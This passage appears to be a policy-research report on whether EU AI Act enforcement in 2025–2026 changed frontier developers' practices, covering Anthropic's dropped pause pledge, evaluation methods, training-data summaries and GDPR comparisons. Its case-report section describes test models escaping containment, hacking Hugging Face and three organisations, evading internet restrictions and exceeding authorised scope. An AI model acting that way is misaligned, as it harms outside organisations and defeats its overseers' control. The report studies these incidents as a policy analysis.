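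The February rewrite does name the EU. Anthropic (2026) lists the Code, along with California and New York laws, among the rules that require developers to have such frameworks, and says it meets them with documents including the compliance framework. But it presents the rules as a success of its own policy, which it says helped inspire them, and does not give them as a reason for changing the policy.

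### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

The most important change of the year went in the opposite direction from the Code. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language in February 2026, about half a year after Anthropic signed the Code.

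Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests of dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, particularly at the US federal level. Third, some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

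The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force an expensive pause. Williams and Freund report that the company gave this as one of its reasons for the rewrite. The incentive mattered by 10 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

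How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. A footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they note that it kept all its existing safeguards. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn much more attention than admitting high risk in a published report.

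Anthropic also remains free to pause, as it clarified in April, but the pledge had made that choice depend less on who was running the company and how close its rivals were.

#### What the Code allows

Under the Code's safety chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), a signatory that rewrites its framework must log the change and inform the AI Office but does not need the Office's approval.

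The new version of the framework must be at least state of the art, and it must describe and justify the signatory's criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator could use the first requirement against a company that drops a practice its peers keep. In November 2025, OpenAI's framework still provided for halting development at its Critical level, so the AI Office could have asked why Anthropic's did not. But that argument weakens if other developers follow Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will treat the rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments, which would lower the state of the art and so weaken the requirement.

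The second requirement raises a harder question. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic justify going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that rivals' models already impose similar risks, if the board and the Trust approve. The Code requires signatories to determine whether the risks "stemming from" their own model are acceptable. Comparing the model with a rival's doesn't establish whether its risks are acceptable, although a signatory that writes its own criteria could try to include the comparison in them.

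In any case, the AI Office would apply these requirements to the framework that Anthropic uses to comply with the Code. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in other documents, so it could drop the pledge from the policy without changing those documents. If a developer puts only its minimum commitments in its legal documents, the regulator has little control over the more ambitious promises it makes elsewhere.

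#### What the case shows about the Act

Anthropic dropped the pledge despite the duties and the signature. This fits the deterrence model, since a long pause could easily cost Anthropic more than the maximum fine, and the Commission could not impose that fine in February 2026.

Anthropic's reasoning also suggests that it expected the Code to do little to restrain its rivals. OpenAI, Google and xAI had signed the chapter that forbids releasing a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had expected that rule to slow them when necessary, it would have had less reason to fear falling behind during a pause. It may have been thinking of Meta and the Chinese developers, which had not signed, but the Act also applies to them if they sell in the EU.

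Effective enforcement could in principle bring back part of the pledge. In Version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment where necessary if it has strong evidence that all the competitors building similarly advanced models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. The AI Office is well placed to collect such evidence because signatories send it their Model Reports. But the reports are mostly confidential, so Anthropic would not see them. The Office might have to publish some of its conclusions before they could affect how one developer responds to another.

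### Scorecards and model cards

When outside scorecards grade developers repeatedly, a change in the total can depend more on how the criteria are weighted than on the company. Suppose a scorecard gives up to 10 points for a pledge to pause and up to 10 for public reporting on risk. After rewriting its safety policy, a developer like Anthropic falls from 8 to 2 on the pledge and rises from 4 to 9 on reporting. Its total falls by one point, but if reporting counts double, the total rises by four. A grade can also improve only because a company has published something it was already doing.

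Researchers can avoid weights by counting how often developers mention the Act. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. They collected about 4.2 million cards (pages that describe a model, dataset or application), along with discussions and records of changes. Two people independently sorted every match into categories and resolved their disagreements together.

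Only 1,394 cards, or about 0.03%, referred to the Act. Of these, 1,128 contained a compliance or responsibility statement, typically a sentence or a paragraph. Some owners claimed to comply, while others made users responsible for complying. The statements mostly covered who was responsible, and seldom how anyone had met the requirements. This resembles paper compliance, though many owners had also produced little documentation.

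The study shows little about frontier developers. Most owners on Hugging Face share small or specialised models, which aren't subject to the extra duties for systemic risk. Many may also rely on the exemptions for open-source models. The researchers collected the cards in September 2026, after the Commission's powers had begun, and have no earlier count for comparison. A developer can also comply without mentioning the Act on a card.

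One discussion they found does describe a company giving something up. The owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew its support for them, partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements and partly to simplify its range of models. A company loses little by giving up old models, but this is a rare case of one publicly naming the Act as a reason for taking a model out of use.

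### Comparing signatories with non-signatories

Economists often study a new rule with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the affected group changed and subtract the change in a group that the rule did not affect. Here, a researcher could score developers' safety practices from 0 to 100 before and after August 2025 and compare signatories with non-signatories. With invented scores:

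| Group | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Non-signatories | 30 | 37 | 7 |

The estimated effect of signing is (72 − 60) − (37 − 30) = 5 points. The method compares only the changes, so signatories' initial 30-point lead does not affect the estimate. It assumes that signatories would also have improved by 7 points if they had not signed.

That assumption is hard to defend when companies choose their own group. Anthropic, for example, saw the Code it signed as building on its own policy. A developer that already plans to improve its testing loses little by signing, while one that plans to cut its safety team has a reason to refuse. The 5 points could then reflect plans the companies already had.

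There are also too few companies for a reliable comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI signed at least the safety chapter, while Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not. If the four non-signatories improved by 2, 3, 4 and 19 points, their average improvement would be 7. If the researcher then excluded the company that improved by 19, perhaps because it had just published its first framework, the average would fall to 3 and the estimated effect of signing would rise from 5 points to 9.

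The three Chinese developers also work under different laws and may depend less on European customers, so a careful researcher might compare the signatories only with Meta. The most striking result this comparison could produce is that Meta improved least of the eight companies. Even that would be weak evidence that signing had an effect, because it would happen one time in eight if signing had none.

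A more basic problem is that Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories. If every developer would have improved by 5 points anyway and the Act added 6 more for all of them, both groups would improve by 11 points and the researcher would wrongly find that the Act had no effect. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information from the AI Office, so they might improve more than signatories, which would make the Code look harmful. At best, the method measures the effect of signing, which is much less interesting than the effect of the Act.

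Developers also copy one another. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that would clearly reduce its main risks at a similar cost. If the Code led Google to adopt such a safeguard and Meta copied it, Meta's score would rise because of the Code, but the comparison would subtract that rise from its estimate of the Code's effect. Copying a rival's weaker policy would also distort the comparison.

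### Comparing practices within one company

A better comparison is between practices that the Code requires and practices that it doesn't, within the same company. The same managers, budget and competitive pressure affect both. If a developer hires more safety staff after a good year, both groups of practices should improve, so comparing them should mostly cancel out the effect of the hiring.

Suppose a researcher lists 20 practices that the Code demands and 20 that it does not, and checks how many a developer follows.

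| Practices (invented figures) | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanded by the Code | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 5 |
| Not demanded | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2 |

The Act and the Code together added an estimated three practices. The researcher can repeat the comparison for each developer, including Meta, because it doesn't require a company that the law doesn't cover.

Sorting the practices takes some care because California began requiring some of the same ones in January 2026. METR (2025) has done part of this sorting in a template for safety frameworks that marks which passages come from the Code or the Act, which from the Californian law and which from neither. Practices that only the EU requires are the most useful for isolating its effect.

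Applied to Anthropic's public documents, the comparison gives a mixed result.

| Practice | Does the Code demand it? | What happened at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cover cyber, radiological and nuclear threats | Yes | In the compliance framework, but removed from the voluntary policy |
| Cover harmful manipulation | Yes | Not a risk category in the voluntary policy or in the summary of the compliance framework |
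| Independent testing of the model | Yes, with exceptions | Still at Anthropic's discretion in the voluntary policy |
| Regular reports on risks and safeguards | Yes, to the AI Office | Added in February 2026, and published |
| Public roadmap of safety goals | No | Added in February 2026 |
| Pledge to pause, with an escape clause | Only in a weaker form | Dropped in February 2026 |

The risk reports look most like an effect of the Code. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, and the Code generally requires developers to update their Model Reports every six months. Williams and Freund think the contents are broadly consistent with expectations under the Code and in California. But Anthropic traces the idea to a report on its safeguards that it wrote in May 2025, before the duties began, and the Code does not require it to publish the full reports. Anthropic introduced the roadmap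 at the same time as the risk reports, although the Code does not require a roadmap.

Harmful manipulation is a better test because the Code names it and Anthropic had made no earlier commitments on it. Anthropic's public documents show no change on this risk, while Google DeepMind added its exploratory threshold within two months of the duties taking effect. The two developers had the same duty but responded differently, at least in public. A researcher with access to what both companies sent the AI Office could check whether Anthropic had covered the risk there.

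The within-company comparison can still mislead. A safety team might finish work on a practice that the Code demands by dropping a useful one that it doesn't. The gap between the two groups of practices would then grow even though the company was no safer. The Code may also demand practices that were already spreading and would have improved faster than the others without it. A researcher can check for this by measuring both groups in 2023 and 2024 as well.

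The same comparison can help separate the effect of enforcement from that of the duties. Between August 2025 and August 2026, it mostly measures the effects of the duties and of anticipated fines. If the required practices improve faster from August 2026 while the others improve at the same pace as before, the Commission's new powers become a more plausible cause.

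## Case reports: the first enforcement steps of 2026

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had used only the mildest of them, the request for information. It was reportedly about to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems that summer. Both companies made expensive changes after those incidents, but the timing mostly suggests causes other than enforcement.

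### From dialogues to formal questions

The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. It uses them to ask how a provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks, and to press for better practices. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the dialogues would continue as before once enforcement starts, though they might intensify. The formal powers are for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve.

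Little is publicly known about what the dialogues achieved, but providers were cooperating to some extent before anyone could compel them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the supervision in that period "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw it from their side. According to KFGO, a Commission spokesperson in May 2026 described OpenAI as proactively offering access, while talks with Anthropic had not got that far.

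In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had reached the internet, where OpenAI's hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations' systems. Both companies informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in Chee (2026). The Commission had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

The first formal requests went out in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date fits better because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them.

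Sources also disagree about how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright and training data, and that the most advanced developers separately got questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said about ten companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly Borak's total, so Mondaq probably reported the total as the number for the copyright group.

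The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The Office also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, and its spokesperson stressed that these were only requests and that dialogue was continuing, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under some other parts of the Act, according to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not give a misleading answer. But the Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models that ignore a request, so the recipients could hardly treat these as optional.

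On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether humans can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient.

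The AI Office asked the two companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

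Bloomberg instead dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which fits August and November. The "investigation" that the press reported in October may therefore have been the August requests. The Office could also have asked something informally between August and November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

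### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. If a model breaks out of a test and attacks a company, it is not obvious which article prevails.

The lawyers Constantin cites think the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

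The official's reading makes practical sense, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but it fits the text less well. The exemption lasts until the model goes on the market, and losing control of a model is hardly the same as marketing it. According to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), Virkkunen said in Dublin that the duties apply to all advanced models placed on the European market, wherever the provider is based, which leaves open what happens before a model is placed there.

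Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has a firmer basis in the text because it relies on the word "development" in Article 55. However, it would leave the exemption with little effect for frontier developers, and a court might not accept that.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the Commission would have to stretch its meaning to include an accident.

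Part of the dispute may depend on facts that the Commission was still collecting in November. If a company was already selling a model in the EU when it escaped from a test, the exemption for work before release would not obviously apply. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models in Anthropic's incidents included Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, so the exemption could apply to some of the company's incidents and not others. The question of which incidents happened in Europe also matters, because the official's reading requires an effect on the EU market.

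The Commission could also take the less ambitious option of fining a developer for an inadequate risk assessment, without claiming any authority over testing. Suppose a model escapes from a test in June and its developer starts selling it in September. Even if the escape falls under the exemption, the developer has to assess the model's risks by September, and it can't do that properly while ignoring the escape. This approach wouldn't work for a model that the developer never releases.

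If the lawyers are right, enforcement can do little directly about how developers contain models during testing, which is when these incidents happened. A developer could still improve its containment because it expects the Commission to win, or because it doesn't want the question settled in a case against it.

### What the developers changed, and when

All the major changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made public came before the Commission named them as recipients.

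| Date in 2026 | Change at a developer | EU step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | – | Enforcement powers begin |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | – |
| 24 August | – | First requests for information |
| 28 August | OpenAI ends the hold on its largest planned training run | – |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | – |
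| 12 September | Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI then promises the same | – |
| 25 September | OpenAI has announced a much broader pause for its most capable models | – |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | – |
| 9 October | – | Commission names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| 6 November | – | Further questions about the incidents |
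| 24 November | Both companies have replied | – |
| 4 December | – | Bloomberg reports planned proceedings |

OpenAI's first pause came before the requests for information, so it cannot have been a response to them. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes that pause and the longer hold on OpenAI's largest run. The first pause could have been a response to the powers that began on 2 August, but this is unlikely under the deterrence model, in which such a costly delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a fine is substantial. In early August, the Commission had not yet sent anyone a formal request. OpenAI had also just discovered that its own agents had attacked another company, which was reason enough to pause and look for the cause.

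The broader pause in September followed further incidents. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Each of these decisions has a more immediate cause than a request that had arrived a month earlier.

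Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations also has an obvious explanation. KultureGeek reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given the model real internet access. Anthropic described the halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a week after the first requests. But the halt lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun before them.

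This halt also shows why counting how many of the Code's practices a company follows can mislead. The Code requires independent external evaluation, and the AI Office had just asked about it, but Anthropic temporarily did less of it because testing had gone wrong. A researcher scoring the company on external evaluation that month might record a decline, even though it is sensible to stop a dangerous test until it is fixed.

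The promise to embed outside evaluators is the change the EU is most likely to have influenced. It came less than three weeks after the AI Office had asked leading developers about external evaluation and sent them guidance on it. But ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the promise as the first step of a plan to slow the industry down. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also arguing for industry-led safety standards around that time, while governments were examining the incidents, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. A company that expects a rule may offer its own version first. If that happened here, the prospect of regulation contributed to the promise, but the regulation the company expected may not have been European.

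#### The other pressures

Other authorities were also investigating. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide probe on 30 September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It is therefore one of the few official pressures that could have influenced the August pause, if the companies knew about it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the breach in early September, too late to influence the August pause but early enough to influence the second one.

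Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating too. Britain's data protection regulator has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their recent agent tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. Punto Informatico lists Australian sites among the targets of escaped agents, so pressure from Australia is another plausible influence. But a foreign inquiry would have the same timing problem as the Commission's.

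Investors and customers had reasons of their own to demand changes. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to go public. Companies that rely on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models presumably don't want a supplier whose agents attack other businesses. Months of news coverage of the Hugging Face attack made these concerns harder to ignore.

The incidents probably mattered most. They came before the official inquiries, they explain what each company chose to pause, and they would have alarmed engineers even without a regulator. The inquiries could have made the pauses longer or the safeguards stricter, but public information doesn't show by how much. The EU probably contributed a modest share of that extra pressure in August and September, because other authorities were asking similar questions and the Commission had not yet threatened any specific company.

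#### One practice the law may already have changed

Developers have little commercial reason, however, to tell the Commission about an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents before the public knew about them and before the Commission could fine the companies. The duty to report, or the prospect of fines for not reporting, is a likely reason. They might also have told a friendly regulator as a courtesy, as they would a large customer.

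But the reporting was incomplete. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A penalty can stop a company from hiding incidents, but it will lead to reports of unnoticed ones only if it also makes the company monitor its agents more closely.

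### What would show an EU contribution

The guidance on external evaluation offers a way to distinguish the EU's influence from other causes. If it includes an unusual provision, such as a particular kind of access or a minimum testing period, and several developers then adopt exactly that, the guidance is more likely to be the cause than the Hugging Face attack, which gave developers a reason to test more carefully but not to choose the same procedure as the EU.

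Researchers could also look at companies that received the safety questions but had no incident. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen attributed incidents to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which could leave about six of the roughly ten companies that received the questions. If these six improved their containment and monitoring soon after 24 August, the requests would be a more plausible cause, although every developer also read the news about the attacks.

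The replies of 24 November should contain better evidence, because the AI Office asked how the companies had changed their practices. A dated list of changes, with the internal decisions behind them, would show whether the Office's questions prompted any of them. Suppose OpenAI's engineers proposed a new monitoring system in July, managers rejected it as too expensive, and the company approved it a week after the Office's request arrived. That would be strong evidence of an EU effect, even though the incident prompted the proposal. Without the internal record, a researcher would attribute the change to the incident alone.

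The companies have an incentive to tell the Commission that they made changes in response to it, so their replies need checking against older records. Most of this material is confidential, but a final decision in formal proceedings could make some of it public.

How long the changes last will also matter, because a legal duty stays in force while fear of another attack and press interest tend to fade. If developers still keep an expensive containment measure in 2028, after two quiet years, enforcement may be part of the reason.

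### The missing training-data summaries

The other set of August requests is less dramatic but provides a cleaner test of enforcement. Since August 2025, developers of new models had been required to publish a summary of training content using the AI Office's template. This duty did not change when the power to enforce it began a year later, so a change in developers' practices around that date is some evidence of the effect of enforcement itself.

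For most of the first year, the duty alone achieved very little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's third generation of models. Tech Policy Press still found none from leading developers in March 2026, as it reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* found that only four providers had published any summaries, all for small or open-source models.

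That had changed by the time enforcement began. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most leading developers had therefore gone from no summaries to at least one in about five months, and the obvious change in that time was that a fine had become possible.

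According to Mondaq, the requests went out 17 days later to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the informal dialogues. By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries.

| | 7 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 39 | 80 |
| Models apparently missing one | 20 | 46 |
| Share found | 66% | 63% |
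| Chinese providers with a summary | 1 | 4 |

The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one hardly changed, because the Lab was also tracking many more models. The added summaries include some for models released since August and some for old models that may not need one until 2027. Microsoft accounts for 12 of the 16 summaries the Lab had found but not yet graded, and several of them are for models from 2023.

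The Chinese companies' cases are more informative. In August the Lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, and named DeepSeek and Tencent as having none. By December, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had each published at least one. Virkkunen has confirmed that some requests went to Chinese companies, but not which ones. These three may well have published because the AI Office asked them to.

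The list of recipients is not public, so nobody outside the Commission can say how many have published since. The requests may not have worked everywhere. IBM, WRITER, ServiceNow and Almawave had models on the December list of missing summaries and none on the list of published ones, but it isn't known whether they received a request. The list of missing summaries is preliminary and leaves out Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei, for which the Lab had found no summaries in August either.

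The frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 24 of the 46 missing summaries, partly because of a dispute about what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lab accepts that OpenAI might not have to publish a second summary if one model is based on the other.

#### Why this test is cleaner

When OpenAI pauses its training after an attack, the attack and the enforcement happen in the same few weeks, so it is hard to tell which one caused the pause. No comparable event in the summer of 2026 pushed companies to describe their training data. The document describing that data is also specific to the EU, since no other government asks for one on the AI Office's template. Anyone can check whether it exists, which removes most of the guesswork about what a company does privately.

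Pressures other than enforcement may have helped prompt the summaries. Journalists covered the missing ones, and the Lab published a list of the companies that lacked one. Copyright owners are suing several developers, and the British data regulator obtained promises from ten developers to improve how they handle personal data in training. But most of these pressures also existed in late 2025, when the leading developers published no summaries.

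The Lab found summaries very hard to locate and came across some by accident on separate pages. It could have become better at searching between August and December, so part of the increase in its counts may be documents that already existed. Better searching is less likely to explain why OpenAI and Google went from no summaries to some, because several organisations had been looking for theirs.

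#### What kind of compliance it produced

The summaries are mostly poor. The Lab grades each one for transparency and usefulness, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's gets a C and a D+, and DeepSeek's gets a D+ for both. Pleias, a small developer of open models, gets an A+ for both, so it is possible to complete the template fully, though this may be easier for a company with fewer sources and fewer lawsuits.

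In August, the Lab complained that providers named Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, without specifying which version they had used. No provider listed the websites it had collected data from, although the template asks for them. The Lab concluded that most providers were filling in the template as a formality. Its staff want more disclosure and grade accordingly, but anyone can confirm that the versions and websites are missing.

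The deterrence model predicts this when a missing document is easy to spot and a bad one is hard to punish. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission does not plan to check the summaries against the training data, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel. A vague summary is therefore the easiest way to avoid a fine.

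The test also concerns transparency and copyright, and publishing a summary is very little burden compared with delaying a release. It shows that companies respond to the prospect of enforcement when compliance is easy, but not that they would hold back a model for the same reason. Still, if companies hadn't published even the summaries, there would have been little reason to expect enforcement to achieve anything harder.

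### How likely a penalty looks

The chance of a penalty depends on the AI Office's ability to notice and prove a breach, and on the Commission's willingness to act.

The Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and companies that build on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider, as Mondaq explains. Such a company might notice that a model's documentation is wrong, but it is unlikely to know how the developer contains a model in testing. For that information, the Office still depends on the developer and its employees.

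#### Staff and evaluators

The AI Office has grown considerably. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 140 staff by June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission had since announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies. If none of them were in the June figure, the total is around 180.

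Some of the growth serves other purposes. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a plan for 53 extra posts in 2025 was partly for running a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI under supervision. If the safety unit's 40 people divided their time equally among the ten or so companies that received safety questions, each company would get about four people. That is enough to read a Model Report carefully, but probably too few to reproduce the tests behind it while also preparing cases against two companies with large legal budgets.

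The Office has also struggled to compete for experts. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with, and found that at least two Office staff had moved to the Institute that year. Outside experts fill part of the gap. The Commission has appointed 60 of them to the scientific panel, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and has a lead scientific adviser for model testing. But panel members advise alongside their other jobs and can't replace a permanent team of evaluators.

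#### Willingness to act

The Commission's preference for dialogue lowers the chance of a fine, at least at first. A developer can reasonably expect a conversation, then a request, then another request, with time to fix the problem at each stage. Enforcement may still improve safety if developers fix problems to avoid the next stage. But this approach gives them little reason to act before the AI Office notices a problem, since the penalty for being caught early is almost nothing.

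Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would change that calculation for every developer, even if they ended without a fine, because they would show how far the Commission is willing to go when the law is disputed and the companies are American. Postponing them from December to January would barely weaken the threat, since the Commission could hardly have issued a fine before 2027 anyway.

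US objections, however, could make the Commission slower to act or more willing to settle for commitments. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the probes to increase tensions. The threat of retaliation doesn't stop the Commission from acting, since it has still fined American technology companies under other laws. American authorities are investigating the same incidents, which may help the Commission by making the case harder to dismiss as European protectionism.

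The US midterm elections in November may also have eased the pressure. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weaker Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely, according to Uuk. But the president still has influence over trade, and an EU that wants a global agreement has a reason to avoid a fight with Washington while it negotiates.

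Within Europe, some groups want the Commission to go further. In November, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. The letter asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify the computing use and test results that developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

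The request for verification is probably the more important one. The AI Office needs little more than a lawyer and proof of a missed deadline to fine a company for ignoring a letter, but fining one for an inadequate safety test also requires people who can run a better test and explain to a court why the company should have done the same.

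## Quasi-experiments on other laws: privacy, platforms and pollution

The AI Act covers only a handful of frontier developers, and all of them have the same duties from the same date. Older laws are easier to study because they cover hundreds or thousands of firms, and some similar firms fall outside them or answer to a different regulator. This lets researchers run quasi-experiments, which compare groups of firms separated by a deadline or a border rather than by random assignment. But a website or a paper mill differs from an AI developer in ways that affect how it responds to a penalty.

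### Websites before and after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations may do with personal data. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and it gave companies a long time to prepare. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. It raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports that national maximums had previously ranged from €12,000 to €600,000.

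Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR introduced its new duties and fines on the same day. A sudden change on that day therefore reflects both, so it is better evidence of the effect of the whole law than of enforcement alone.

Websites suit this research because outsiders can see part of what the sites do with data. Loading a page usually makes the visitor's browser contact other companies' servers, for instance to fetch an advertisement or count the visit. Anyone with the right software can record these requests, each of which can pass on personal data.

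Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each site contacted, about 16 on average. They sorted the sites by location and audience, because the GDPR doesn't apply when both are outside the EU. For each group, they fitted one trend line before the GDPR deadline and another after it, then measured the gap between the two lines at the deadline.

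| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

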